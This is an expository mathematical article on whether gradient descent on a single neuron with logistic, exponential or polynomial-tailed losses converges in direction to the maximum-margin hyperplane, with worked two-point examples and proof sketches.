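# Does gradient descent on a single neuron find the maximum-margin hyperplane? The role of the activation and the loss

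## What is being asked when a neuron is trained to separate two classes?

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function called the activation. Neural networks consist of many neurons, but a single one can sort points into two classes by putting those with a positive weighted sum in one class and those with a negative sum in the other. The border between the classes is a flat boundary called a hyperplane, which is a line if the points lie in a plane and a plane if they lie in three-dimensional space.

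If one hyperplane separates the training points of two classes, infinitely many others usually do too. Exactly one of them, the maximum-margin hyperplane, lies as far as possible from the nearest training point. The support vector machine finds it by explicitly maximising this distance. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method from separable data to data that no hyperplane separates.

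Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neuron, lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the neuron does on the training points. It isn't explicitly set up to maximize the margin. Even so, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the hyperplane turns towards the maximum-margin one for the most common neuron, which has a sigmoid activation and a cross-entropy loss. With some other activations and losses, gradient descent leads to a different hyperplane. A training method's tendency towards one solution among many that fit the data equally well, without an explicit penalty favouring that solution, is called implicit bias.

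### The neuron and its hyperplane

Let x be an input, a list of d numbers, and w the weight vector, a list of the same length. The pre-activation is the weighted sum

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

and the neuron's output is the activation applied to this number. A linear neuron has the identity as its activation, so it puts out the pre-activation unchanged. A sigmoid neuron uses σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is max(0, z), and the leaky ReLU replaces the flat half of that function with a line of small positive slope.

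The neuron puts x in class +1 if w·x is positive and in class −1 if it is negative. For a sigmoid neuron, w·x is positive exactly when the output exceeds 1/2. The boundary, w·x = 0, is a hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to w. The activation does not appear in this equation, so a linear neuron and a sigmoid neuron with the same weights have the same boundary. The activation can affect the hyperplane only by affecting which weights training reaches.

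Many neurons also add a constant, called the bias, to the weighted sum, which lets the hyperplane move off the origin. The bias complicates the comparison with a support vector machine, so until the section on bias, "neuron" means a neuron without a bias.

Each training point has a label y, either +1 or −1. The signed margin of the point is

u = y (w·x),

which is positive exactly when the neuron classifies the point correctly. Since y(w·x) equals w·(yx), one can multiply every input by its label at the outset and then forget the labels. Soudry and colleagues do this, and so does Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*. Geometrically, the trick reflects every point of class −1 through the origin and gives it the label +1. A hyperplane through the origin that had the two classes on opposite sides now has all the points on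 one side. From here on x₁, …, x_n are the points after this reflection, and the signed margin of the i-th point is simply u_i = w·x_i.

The data are linearly separable if some w gives every point a signed margin strictly above zero. The inequality must be strict because w = 0 gives every point a signed margin of exactly zero and separates nothing. A finite number of strict inequalities still hold after any small enough change to w, so in two or more dimensions every separating direction is surrounded by a cone of others. All separators make zero errors on the training points, but Vardi (2022) points out in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that some may do well on new data and others badly.

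### The hard-margin problem

The distance from a point x_i to the hyperplane is its signed margin divided by the length of w, provided the neuron classifies the point correctly. The margin of a separating w is the smallest of these distances:

margin(w) = min_i (w·x_i) / ‖w‖.

Doubling w doubles every signed margin but does not change any training point's distance from the hyperplane. A neuron can therefore have huge signed margins even when its hyperplane passes very close to a training point.

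To find the w with the largest margin, one can use this freedom of scale, and Sutherland (2025), in *Implicit Regularization and Margins*, goes through the steps. Every separating w has a multiple whose smallest signed margin is exactly 1, and that multiple defines the same hyperplane. For such a w the margin is 1/‖w‖, so the largest margin belongs to the shortest vector. This gives the hard-margin problem:

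minimise ½‖w‖² subject to w·x_i ≥ 1 for every i.

The objective is strictly convex and the constraints define a convex set, so for separable data the problem has exactly one solution, ŵ. Its margin is 1/‖ŵ‖.

One can recognise the solution without searching for it, by means of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard optimality conditions for problems with inequality constraints. A vector ŵ solves the hard-margin problem exactly when there are numbers α₁, …, α_n such that

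- ŵ = α₁x₁ + … + α_n x_n, with every α_i ≥ 0;
- ŵ·x_i ≥ 1 for every i;
- α_i = 0 for every point with ŵ·x_i > 1.

Sutherland proves directly that these conditions suffice. Take any other vector v that meets the constraints. Then ŵ·v is the sum of the terms α_i(x_i·v), and since each x_i·v is at least 1, this is at least the sum of the α_i. That sum equals ŵ·ŵ, because α_i is nonzero only where ŵ·x_i = 1. So ŵ·v ≥ ‖ŵ‖². Since ŵ·v is also at most ‖ŵ‖‖v‖, dividing by ‖ŵ‖ gives ‖v‖ ≥ ‖ŵ‖, so no vector that meets the constraints is shorter than ŵ.

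The points with ŵ·x_i = 1 are the support vectors, the training points nearest to the maximum-margin hyperplane. They determine it completely. If one deletes any of the other points, the three conditions still hold for the ones that remain, and the solution stays where it was. (A support vector can also have α_i = 0, though Soudry and colleagues show that this happens only for exceptional data sets, of measure zero.)

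A large margin is useful because a training point has to move at least that far before the neuron changes its class. Standard bounds on the error on new data also tighten as the margin grows. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, is cautious about how much these bounds explain, because the hyperplane with the best bound need not have the best test performance.

### The two-point example

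The smallest interesting case has two training points in the plane, (1, 0) and (0, 2), both with label +1. This case also represents two-class data, such as (1, 0) with label +1 and (0, −2) with label −1, because the reflection turns the second point into (0, 2) with label +1.

The signed margins are w₁ for the first point and 2w₂ for the second. Any w with two positive entries therefore separates the data, which leaves a full quarter-turn of directions to choose from. The hard-margin problem is to minimise ½(w₁² + w₂²) subject to w₁ ≥ 1 and 2w₂ ≥ 1. The two constraints have nothing to do with each other, so the best choice is to make each entry as small as its own constraint permits:

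ŵ = (1, 1/2), ‖ŵ‖ = √5/2, margin = 2/√5 ≈ 0.894.

The KKT conditions confirm it. We have (1, 1/2) = 1·(1, 0) + ¼·(0, 2), so the coefficients are 1 and 1/4, both positive, and both points are support vectors with signed margin 1. Some other separating directions do noticeably worse:

| Direction of w | Distance of (1, 0) | Distance of (0, 2) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.447 | 1.789 | 0.447 |
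| (1, 1) | 0.707 | 1.414 | 0.707 |
| (1, 1/2) | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| (4, 1) | 0.970 | 0.485 | 0.485 |

The best direction leans towards (1, 0) because that point is closer to the origin and so harder to keep far from the hyperplane. No hyperplane through the origin can be more than 1 away from it.

### Gradient descent and the composed loss

Training starts from some weight vector w(0) and repeats the step

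w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)).

Here L is the total loss over the training points, ∇L is its gradient (the direction in which L rises fastest) and η > 0 is the step size. As η shrinks to zero, the sequence approaches a smooth curve that satisfies the differential equation dw/dt = −∇L(w), which is called gradient flow. Vardi notes that many theorems are about gradient flow because it is often easier to analyse.

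The loss compares the neuron's output with a target, and the output is the activation applied to the pre-activation. Because the activation is fixed, one can fold it into the loss to get a composed loss that is a function of the pre-activation alone. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) formally defines a composite loss as a loss on probability estimates composed with the inverse of a "link" function, where the inverse link acts as the activation. The links in that paper are invertible and a ReLU is not, but a ReLU can be folded into the loss in the same way.

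A sigmoid neuron's output p = σ(z), where z = w·x is the pre-activation before the reflection, estimates the probability that the label is +1. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the neuron assigns to the true label.

- If y = +1, the loss is −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)).
- If y = −1, the loss is −log(1 − σ(z)). Since 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), this equals log(1 + e^z).

In both cases the exponent is minus the signed margin, so the composed loss is

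ℓ(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)).

A sigmoid neuron trained with cross-entropy minimises the logistic loss, so it is equivalent to logistic regression. Vardi describes logistic regression as a single neuron with no activation because the sigmoid can be treated as part of the loss instead of the neuron. Gradient descent on w takes the same steps either way. A claim such as "sigmoid neurons find the maximum margin" is incomplete without the loss, because composing the same sigmoid with squared error gives a different function to minimise.

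With the total loss L(w) = Σ ℓ(w·x_i), the training step becomes

w(t+1) = w(t) + η Σ |ℓ′(u_i)| x_i

for any composed loss that falls as u grows. Each step adds to w a non-negative multiple of every training point. The multiplier |ℓ′(u_i)|, the size of the slope of the composed loss at that point, is the pull of the point. For the logistic loss the pull is 1/(1 + e^u), which is one half at u = 0 and shrinks towards zero as the point gets safer. The University of Edinburgh's *Single layer Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides, has the same gradient in its more familiar form, output minus target, times input.

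In the two-point example with w(0) = 0 and η = 1, both points start with signed margin 0 and pull 1/2, so the first step gives w = ½(1, 0) + ½(0, 2) = (0.5, 1). This is the direction (1, 2) from the table, and its margin of 0.447 is half the best possible. The signed margins are now 0.5 and 2 and the pulls are 0.378 and 0.119, so the second step gives w ≈ (0.878, 1.238). This raises the margin to 0.578, but we can't infer the limit from two steps.

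### Why the question is about direction

On separable data the loss has no minimum, so we can't find out where gradient descent ends by looking for one. The logistic loss is positive at every finite u, so L(w) is never zero. But if w separates the data, multiplying it by a larger and larger number λ sends every signed margin to infinity and the total loss to zero. Wu (2025) observes this in *GD converges to max-margin solutions* for the closely related exponential loss e^(−u).

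Nor can gradient descent get stuck somewhere along the way. The argument in Soudry and colleagues is short. Let v be any separating vector. The product of v with the gradient is

v·∇L(w) = Σ ℓ′(w·x_i)(v·x_i),

in which every ℓ′ is negative and every v·x_i is positive. The sum is below zero at every finite w, so the gradient never vanishes. Yet for a smooth loss and a small enough step size, the gradient along the path of gradient descent must tend to zero. (For the logistic loss on the two-point example, their condition on the step size comes to η < 2.) The only way to reconcile these facts is for every term in the sum to fade out, which means that every pull tends to zero and every signed margin grows without bound. Hence the neuron eventually classifies all the points correctly, the loss tends to zero, and the length of w tends to infinity.

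So w(t) itself has no limit. The hyperplane may well have one, since it depends only on the direction w/‖w‖, so w and 100w define the same boundary. Zhao also notes that enlarging a separator lowers the loss but leaves the classifier unchanged. The length still affects the outputs of a sigmoid neuron. At w = (1, 1/2) the output on both training points is 0.73, and at ten times that vector it is 0.99995, so the predictions become more confident but the boundary does not move. Convergence in direction means that w(t)/‖w(t)‖ approaches a limit, whether or not the length does, and the precise question is whether that limit is ŵ/‖ŵ‖.

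The value of the loss cannot explain why gradient descent ends up in one separating direction rather than another. In the two-point example, the vector (10, 5) points in exactly the maximum-margin direction and has a total logistic loss of about 9 × 10⁻⁵. The vector (20, 20) points in a worse direction, with margin 0.707, but has a lower loss of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The loss approaches zero along every separating direction as the weight vector grows, so the explanation has to lie in the path that gradient descent takes.

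## Why does a logistic neuron end at the maximum-margin hyperplane?

With the logistic loss, a training point's contribution to each gradient step shrinks roughly like e^(−u) as its signed margin u grows. All the signed margins grow without bound, but the contributions of the points nearest the hyperplane shrink most slowly. After enough training, these points supply nearly all of each step, so the weight vector becomes approximately a sum of positive multiples of them. By the KKT conditions, such a vector points in the maximum-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues proved this for the logistic loss and similar losses.

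### The theorem

The theorem assumes the following about the data, the composed loss ℓ and the step size η.

- The data are linearly separable.
- The loss is positive and differentiable, and it decreases strictly towards zero as u grows.
- The loss is β-smooth, which means that its slope ℓ′ changes by at most β times the change in u.
- The slope does not tend to zero as u goes to minus infinity.
- The pull has a tight exponential tail. For all large enough u, it lies between c(1 − e^(−μ₋u))e^(−au) and c(1 + e^(−μ₊u))e^(−au), where a, c, μ₋ and μ₊ are positive constants.
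- The step size is below 2/(βσ²max), where σmax is the largest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the training points.

The logistic loss meets all the conditions. Its slope tends to −1 at minus infinity, it is β-smooth with β = 1/4, and for positive u the negative of its slope, 1/(1 + e^u), lies between (1 − e^(−u))e^(−u) and e^(−u), so a = c = 1. For other losses, rescaling the inputs and the step size can make a and c equal to 1.

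The exponential loss e^(−u) needs an amendment, because it gets steeper without limit as u falls and so has no single β. Soudry and colleagues note that a step size below 1/L(w(0)) keeps the curvature along the path bounded. (This presumes inputs of length at most 1.)

Under these assumptions, and from any starting point, the weights follow

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the solution of the hard-margin problem and log is the natural logarithm. The residual ρ(t) grows at most as fast as log log t, and for almost all data sets it is bounded. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so data drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability one. In either case ρ(t)/log t tends to zero, and therefore w(t)/‖w(t)‖ tends to ŵ/‖ŵ‖.

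The starting point and the step size do not appear in the leading term ŵ log t, so they can affect the residual but not the neuron's limiting direction.

### Why the loss goes to zero

The proof begins with a lemma that extends the earlier argument about the logistic loss to other losses. The lemma shows that the total loss tends to zero, and that the length of w and every signed margin tend to infinity. It requires all the assumptions except the exponential tail.

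We already know that the gradient is never zero at a finite w, because its product with any separating vector is negative. Choosing ŵ as the separating vector gives a more useful statement. Since ŵ·x_i ≥ 1 for every point,

−ŵ·∇L(w) = Σ |ℓ′(u_i)| (ŵ·x_i) ≥ Σ |ℓ′(u_i)|.

The left side is at most ‖ŵ‖‖∇L(w)‖, so this also bounds the sum of all the pulls. If the gradient tends to zero, so does every pull.

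To see that the gradient does tend to zero, note first that the total loss is itself smooth, with constant B = βσ²max. (One factor of σmax comes from turning a change in the weights into changes in the signed margins, the other from turning changes in the pulls back into a change in the gradient.) For any function with this property, a gradient step satisfies

L(w(t+1)) ≤ L(w(t)) − η(1 − ηB/2)‖∇L(w(t))‖².

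The factor η(1 − ηB/2) is positive exactly when η lies between 0 and 2/B, which is the reason for the condition on the step size. Each step then lowers the loss by at least this factor times the squared length of the gradient. The loss starts at L(w(0)) and can't fall below zero, so the squared lengths over all steps sum to at most L(w(0))/(η(1 − ηB/2)). Because this sum is finite, the gradient tends to zero, and so does every pull.

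The last step of the proof is to show that the signed margins grow as the pulls vanish. The pull is a continuous and strictly positive function of u, so it can approach zero only if u goes to plus or minus infinity. The assumption that the slope does not vanish rules out minus infinity. Every signed margin therefore goes to plus infinity, and the loss of each point tends to zero. The length of w also grows without bound, because u_i is at most ‖w‖‖x_i‖.

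Without that assumption, a point with a very negative signed margin could contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and gradient descent could leave it on the wrong side of the hyperplane. This can happen with a sigmoid neuron trained on squared error.

Soudry and colleagues point out that the argument doesn't require convexity. The pull may rise and fall several times as u increases, as long as it stays positive and eventually settles into its exponential tail. For a general non-convex function, the gradient may vanish because the path is approaching a saddle point or a poor local minimum. That can't happen here, because the gradient is nonzero at every finite point.

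### Why the nearest points decide the direction

The lemma leaves the direction open, and to find it we need the tail. Suppose that the loss is exactly e^(−u), so that the pull is e^(−u) too, and suppose for now that w(t)/‖w(t)‖ has some limit w∞. Then we can write w(t) = g(t)w∞ + ρ(t), where g(t) grows without bound and ρ(t) becomes negligible compared with g(t). The pull of the i-th point is

exp(−g(t) w∞·x_i) × exp(−ρ(t)·x_i).

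If one point has w∞·x = 1 and another has w∞·x = 1.5, the first factor for the farther point is e^(−g/2) times that for the nearer one. This ratio is 0.0067 at g = 10 and 0.000045 at g = 20. The second factor can't offset this difference in the long run, because ρ grows more slowly than g. So as training goes on, only the points with the smallest w∞·x_i, which are the points nearest to the limiting hyperplane, contribute noticeably to the gradient.

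The vector w(t) is the starting vector plus the sum of all the steps. Its length goes to infinity, so the share contributed by the starting vector and any fixed number of early steps tends to zero. The later steps are non-negative combinations of the nearest points, up to an error that tends to zero, so w∞ is also such a combination. If we rescale w∞ so that its smallest signed margin is 1, it satisfies all the KKT conditions and therefore equals ŵ.

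With an exponential tail, the ratio of two points' pulls depends on the difference between their signed margins, which grows as w gets longer. If the pull fell like 1/u² instead, the ratio would depend on the quotient of the signed margins. This quotient does not change as w gets longer, so the farther points would keep a fixed share of the gradient.

The logarithm in the theorem also comes from the exponential tail. If w = gŵ, each support vector has signed margin g and pull e^(−g), so dg/dt is proportional to e^(−g). Solving this gives g as log t plus a constant.

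### The two-point example, solved exactly

For the points (1, 0) and (0, 2), under exponential loss and gradient flow, we can write down the whole path. The total loss is e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂), so the two weights evolve separately:

dw₁/dt = e^(−w₁), dw₂/dt = 2e^(−2w₂).

The first equation says that e^(w₁) grows at speed 1, and the second that e^(2w₂) grows at speed 4. Starting from the origin, where both quantities equal 1, we get

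w₁(t) = log(1 + t), w₂(t) = ½ log(1 + 4t).

At the start both points have pull 1, and the weights move in the direction (1, 2), as they did with the logistic loss. This raises the signed margin of (0, 2) four times as fast as that of (1, 0), so the pull of (0, 2) drops sooner. At time t the pulls of (1, 0) and (0, 2) are 1/(1 + t) and 1/(1 + 4t). Their ratio tends to 4 to 1, which is the ratio of the KKT coefficients, 1 and 1/4. A step that combines the points in this ratio has the direction (1, 1/2).

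The weights themselves approach the same direction, because w₂/w₁ tends to 1/2. To find the residual, subtract ŵ log t = (log t, ½ log t) from the weights:

ρ(t) = (log(1 + 1/t), ½ log(4 + 1/t)) → (0, log 2).

| t | w₁ | w₂ | w₂/w₁ | ρ(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.805 | 1.161 | (0.693, 0.805) |
| 10 | 2.398 | 1.857 | 0.774 | (0.095, 0.705) |
| 100 | 4.615 | 2.997 | 0.649 | (0.010, 0.694) |
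| 10,000 | 9.210 | 5.298 | 0.575 | (0.000, 0.693) |
| 1,000,000 | 13.816 | 7.601 | 0.550 | (0.000, 0.693) |

By t = 100 the residual has almost reached its limit, but the ratio w₂/w₁ is still well above 1/2. The direction converges slowly because the remaining error is a nearly constant vector divided by a length that grows only logarithmically.

Soudry and colleagues have a second theorem that predicts the residual. For almost all data sets, if the support vectors span the data, ρ(t) converges to a vector w̃ that satisfies

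η exp(−x_i·w̃) = α_i for every support vector x_i.

Time in gradient flow corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by η, so the factor η drops out. With w̃ = (0, log 2), the first point gives exp(0) = 1 and the second exp(−2 log 2) = 1/4. These are the coefficients α₁ and α₂, as the theorem requires.

For gradient descent with a small step size η, the same condition gives w̃ = (0, log 2) + ŵ log η, so changing η shifts the residual only along ŵ. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023) showed in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* that this holds in general. The part of the residual perpendicular to ŵ is the vector v that minimises the sum of exp(−v·x_i) over the support vectors, subject to v being perpendicular to ŵ, and this problem does not involve η. In the example, v = s(−1, 2) and the sum is e^s + e^(−4s), which is smallest at s = (log 4)/5 ≈ 0.277. This matches the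 perpendicular part of (0, log 2), which is 0.277 × (−1, 2).

The residual also tends to (0, log 2) from an arbitrary starting point w(0), where the path is w₁ = log(t + e^(w₁(0))) and w₂ = ½ log(4t + e^(2w₂(0))). The limit doesn't depend on w(0) because the two training points span the plane. If (1, 0) were the only training point, w₂ would keep its initial value, since every step would be a multiple of (1, 0). The direction would still converge to (1, 0), because w₁ would grow without bound while w₂ stayed fixed.

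### A full proof for gradient flow

In the argument about the nearest points, we assumed that the direction of w has a limit. We can't assume this in a rigorous proof, because w might keep turning forever as it grows. Soudry and colleagues instead guess a path for w and show that the true path stays within a bounded distance of it. The proof is short for exponential loss and gradient flow.

Suppose that every support vector has a positive coefficient α_i, and choose w̃ so that exp(−x_i·w̃) = α_i for each of them. (For almost all data sets the support vectors are linearly independent, so such a w̃ exists.) The guess is ŵ log t + w̃, and the deviation from it is

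r(t) = w(t) − ŵ log t − w̃.

Write z_i for r·x_i. A support vector has ŵ·x_i = 1, so its signed margin is log t + w̃·x_i + z_i and its pull is α_i e^(−z_i)/t. The guess moves at the speed ŵ/t, which equals Σ α_i x_i/t. Subtracting one from the other and taking the product with r gives

½ d‖r‖²/dt = (1/t) Σ α_i (e^(−z_i) − 1) z_i + Σ e^(−u_j) z_j,

where the first sum runs over the support vectors and the second over all the other points.

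The first sum is never positive, because the bracket has the opposite sign to z_i whenever z_i is nonzero. When a support vector's signed margin is larger than the guess predicts, that point pulls less than predicted, and when the margin is smaller, it pulls more. Both effects reduce the deviation.

The second sum can increase ‖r‖² by only a finite amount in total. For the points that are not support vectors, ŵ·x_j is at least some θ > 1, so their terms contain a factor of at most t^(−θ) once t ≥ 1. Since z e^(−z) never exceeds 1, the second sum is at most a constant times t^(−θ), and the integral of this from 1 to infinity is finite because θ > 1. The deviation r is therefore bounded, as is the residual ρ = r + w̃, so w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to the maximum-margin direction.

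The proof for actual gradient descent has the same structure but more error terms, because the steps have finite size, the increments log(t+1) − log t only approximate 1/t, and a loss like the logistic one is only approximately exponential. Soudry and colleagues show that each of these errors adds up to a finite amount over all of training. For the finite steps, they reuse the lemma's result that the squared lengths of the gradients have a finite sum.

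### When a support vector has coefficient zero

We cannot choose w̃ this way if some support vector has α_i = 0, because exp(−x_i·w̃) is positive for every finite w̃. The points (1, 0) and (1, 1), both with label +1, are an example. The hard-margin problem has the constraints w₁ ≥ 1 and w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and its solution is ŵ = (1, 0). Both points have signed margin 1, so both are support vectors, but ŵ = 1·(1, 0) + 0·(1, 1), so the second point has coefficient zero. Data like these are called degenerate. If the first coordinate of (1, 1) changes slightly, the point either stops being a support vector or gets a positive coefficient.

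Under exponential loss and gradient flow, the second weight satisfies dw₂/dt = e^(−w₁)e^(−w₂). Since w₁ grows like log t, e^(−w₁) is close to 1/t, so dw₂/dt ≈ e^(−w₂)/t and w₂ grows like log log t. The residual is therefore unbounded, but log log t becomes negligible next to log t as t grows, so the direction still tends to (1, 0).

Soudry and colleagues covered almost all data sets in the conference version of their paper and added the degenerate ones in the later version. They take each support vector with coefficient zero, subtract its component in the span of the other support vectors, and solve a new hard-margin problem for what is left. The solution, multiplied by log log t, is the next term in w(t). If the new problem is also degenerate, they repeat the procedure to get a term in log log log t, and continue until no support vectors with coefficient zero remain. In the example, the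 leftover part of (1, 1) is (0, 1), which gives the term (0, 1) log log t.

In parallel, Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, proved convergence from w = 0 to the maximum-margin direction for all separable data, with logistic or exponential loss. Their method is different and does not treat degenerate data separately. For exponential loss and gradient flow, the proof reduces to two inequalities. Let γ = 1/‖ŵ‖ be the largest possible margin and û = ŵ/‖ŵ‖ the maximum-margin direction.

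The first inequality shows that a small loss forces w to extend far along û. The numbers q_i = γ²α_i are non-negative and add up to 1, because the α_i add up to ‖ŵ‖². The average of the signed margins with these weights is Σ q_i u_i = γ²(ŵ·w) = γ(û·w). Since the exponential function is convex, e^(−γ(û·w)) is at most Σ q_i e^(−u_i), which is at most L(w). Taking logarithms,

γ(û·w) ≥ −log L(w).

The second inequality shows that the loss is small relative to the length of w. In gradient flow the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², so −log L rises at the rate ‖∇L‖²/L. For the exponential loss the pulls add up to L, and each û·x_i is at least γ, so ‖∇L‖ ≥ γL. Hence −log L rises at a rate of at least γ‖∇L‖, while the length of w grows at a rate of at most ‖∇L‖. At the start w = 0 and L = n, the number of training points. It follows that

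−log L(w(t)) ≥ γ‖w(t)‖ − log n.

Together the inequalities give

û·w(t)/‖w(t)‖ ≥ 1 − log n/(γ‖w(t)‖).

The left side is the cosine of the angle between w(t) and the maximum-margin direction. As the length of w grows without bound, the cosine tends to 1. The argument still holds if a support vector has coefficient zero, since its q_i is then 0. For actual gradient steps, with suitably scaled inputs and step size, Ji and Telgarsky get the same bound with 1 + log n in place of log n. For the logistic loss, they start the argument only once the loss is small, when the logistic and exponential losses nearly agree.

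Ji and Telgarsky use the same reasoning to prove that the vector with the lowest loss among all vectors no longer than w(t) also converges to the maximum-margin direction. So among long vectors of equal length, the loss is lowest near the maximum-margin direction, and gradient descent converges to that direction. This method does not give the detailed path of w(t), with its leading term ŵ log t and its limiting residual.

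### Larger steps

The bound on the step size guarantees that the loss falls at every step. In practice people often train with larger steps, and the loss then oscillates as it falls. Wu and colleagues saw this when they trained a logistic classifier on 1,000 images of handwritten zeros and eights. The loss fell steadily with a step size of 0.01, but with step sizes of 0.1 and above it oscillated while still falling in the long run.

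They proved that, for the logistic loss, the maximum-margin limit still holds with any constant step size. Their theorem assumes that every support vector has a positive coefficient and that the support vectors span the data, though they conjecture that it holds without these assumptions. Because the loss need not fall at every step, the proof treats movement along ŵ and perpendicular to it separately. The weights grow at least like log t along ŵ but stay bounded perpendicular to it, because any sideways move lowers the signed margin of at least one support vector, which strengthens that point's pull on the weights.

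For the exponential loss, this correction can be far too strong. Wu and colleagues use the points (γ, 1) and (γ, −1), both with label +1, where γ is below 1/4 and the maximum-margin direction is (1, 0). Take γ = 0.2, a step size of 4 and the starting vector (0, 1). The first step overshoots to about (2.5, −8.4). The first point now has a signed margin of −7.9 and a pull of about 2,700, so the next step moves the second weight to about 10,900. After that, the second weight changes sign at every step, the loss goes to infinity, and the weight vector's direction never converges. With the logistic loss, no pull can exceed 1, so with the same data, start and step size, the second weight stays between −4 and 4 and the first grows without bound.

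## Which loss functions lead to the maximum margin?

If the neuron's output is linear, the limiting hyperplane depends mainly on how quickly the loss flattens as the signed margin u grows. Gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin hyperplane if the size of the loss's slope shrinks faster than every power of 1/u and the loss's tail is regular enough. If the slope shrinks like a fixed power of 1/u, gradient descent generally converges to a different hyperplane. With losses that reach their minimum at a finite signed margin, such as the hinge loss and the squared loss, the weights converge to a finite vector, which need not point in the maximum-margin direction.

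### A polynomial tail on two points

Suppose that the slope of the loss is −(1 + u)^(−p) for u ≥ 0, with p > 1. For p = 2 the loss is 1/(1 + u). On the points (1, 0) and (0, 2), gradient flow again treats the two weights separately:

dw₁/dt = (1 + w₁)^(−p), dw₂/dt = 2(1 + 2w₂)^(−p).

It follows that (1 + w₁)^(p+1) grows at the constant speed p + 1, and (1 + 2w₂)^(p+1) at four times that speed. Starting from the origin, we get

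1 + w₁ = (1 + (p+1)t)^(1/(p+1)), 1 + 2w₂ = (1 + 4(p+1)t)^(1/(p+1)),

so w₂/w₁ tends to ½·4^(1/(p+1)). The maximum-margin direction has w₂/w₁ = ½, which this limit approaches only as p grows.

| p | Limit of w₂/w₁ | Margin in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.794 | 0.783 |
| 3 | 0.707 | 0.816 |
| 5 | 0.630 | 0.846 |
| 10 | 0.567 | 0.870 |
| 100 | 0.507 | 0.892 |
| exponential loss | 0.500 | 0.894 |

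The factor 4 also appears under exponential loss, where 2w₂ = log(1 + 4t), but there it only adds about log 4 to the signed margin of (0, 2), which becomes negligible as the signed margins grow. Under a loss with a polynomial tail, it multiplies the signed margin by 4^(1/(p+1)), and longer training does not remove this factor.

The example comes from *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019). The loss is 1/u for u > 1 and continues as a straight line below that. It gives the same limit as p = 2. The starting point doesn't affect the limit, because once both signed margins exceed 1, w₁³ and w₂³ grow at constant rates and their initial values become negligible.

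### A condition for vanishing regularisation

The role of the tail was known before anyone studied it for gradient descent. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2003), in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, considered explicit regularisation, in which one minimises

L(w) + λ‖w‖²

and then lets the penalty weight λ shrink to zero. They asked for which losses the direction of the minimiser tends to the maximum-margin direction on separable data. For a loss that never increases with u, they proved that it does if there is some T > 0, possibly infinite, such that

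ℓ((1 − ε)u)/ℓ(u) → ∞ as u approaches T from below, for every ε between 0 and 1.

The condition requires that, as the signed margin u grows, reducing it by any fixed fraction ε multiplies the loss by a factor that grows without bound. For the exponential loss this factor is e^(εu), so a 10% reduction at u = 100 multiplies the loss by about 22,000. The logistic loss behaves the same way at large u. The loss 1/u does not meet the condition, because the factor is 1/(1 − ε) and a 10% reduction multiplies the loss by 1.11 at every u.

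The proof for T = ∞ compares two vectors of the same length B that separate the data with margins m₁ > m₂ per unit length. Under the larger-margin vector, all n points have a signed margin of at least Bm₁, so the total loss is at most nℓ(Bm₁). Under the other vector, at least one point has signed margin Bm₂, so the total loss is at least ℓ(Bm₂). Once B is large enough, the condition makes ℓ(Bm₂) more than n times ℓ(Bm₁), so the larger-margin vector has the lower total loss. Both vectors have the same penalty because they have the same length.

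With a finite T, the condition covers losses that reach zero. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), and its square both satisfy it with T = 1. Rosset and colleagues conjectured that the condition is also necessary for convex losses that tend to zero.

### From the regularised solution to gradient descent

Gradient descent has no penalty, so connecting it to the penalized problem takes a further argument. For the logistic and exponential losses, Ji and Telgarsky had already shown that gradient descent converges to the same direction as the lowest-loss vector of bounded length does as the length bound grows. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (Ji, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) extended this result to any convex, differentiable loss that strictly decreases to zero.

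Let w̄(B) be the vector with the lowest total loss among all vectors of length at most B. The vectors w̄(B) for increasing B form the regularisation path, which depends on the data and the loss but not on any training method. The theorem is that, for separable data and small enough steps, w(t)/‖w(t)‖ has a limit exactly when w̄(B)/B has one, and that the two limits are equal.

One half of the proof is short for gradient flow. Suppose that w̄(B)/B tends to a unit vector ū. Ji and colleagues show that ū separates the data. It follows that for any α > 0 and any long enough w, the vector v = (1 + α)‖w‖ū has a loss no higher than that of w. In other words, going slightly farther along ū is at least as good as any other choice. A convex function lies above its tangent planes, so L(v) ≤ L(w) implies

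−∇L(w)·(v − w) ≥ 0.

Under gradient flow −∇L(w) is the velocity dw/dt. Substituting v and dividing by (1 + α)‖w‖ gives

(dw/dt)·ū ≥ (1/(1 + α)) d‖w‖/dt.

For each unit that w gains in length, it therefore moves at least 1/(1 + α) units along ū. Since the length of w goes to infinity, the cosine of the angle between w and ū eventually exceeds any number below 1/(1 + α). This holds for every α > 0, so the cosine tends to 1. The proof of the converse uses the fact that a small gradient step never increases the distance to a vector whose loss is no higher than the loss after the step.

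The theorem also lets us find limits without solving a differential equation. The negative gradient at w̄(B) must be parallel to w̄(B), because otherwise turning the vector without lengthening it would lower the loss. In the two-point example with pull u^(−p), if the limit direction is (1, r), the signed margins are in the ratio 1 to 2r. The pulls are then in the ratio 1 to (2r)^(−p), so the negative gradient has direction (1, 2(2r)^(−p)). This is parallel to (1, r) when (2r)^(p+1) = 4, which is the limit found above.

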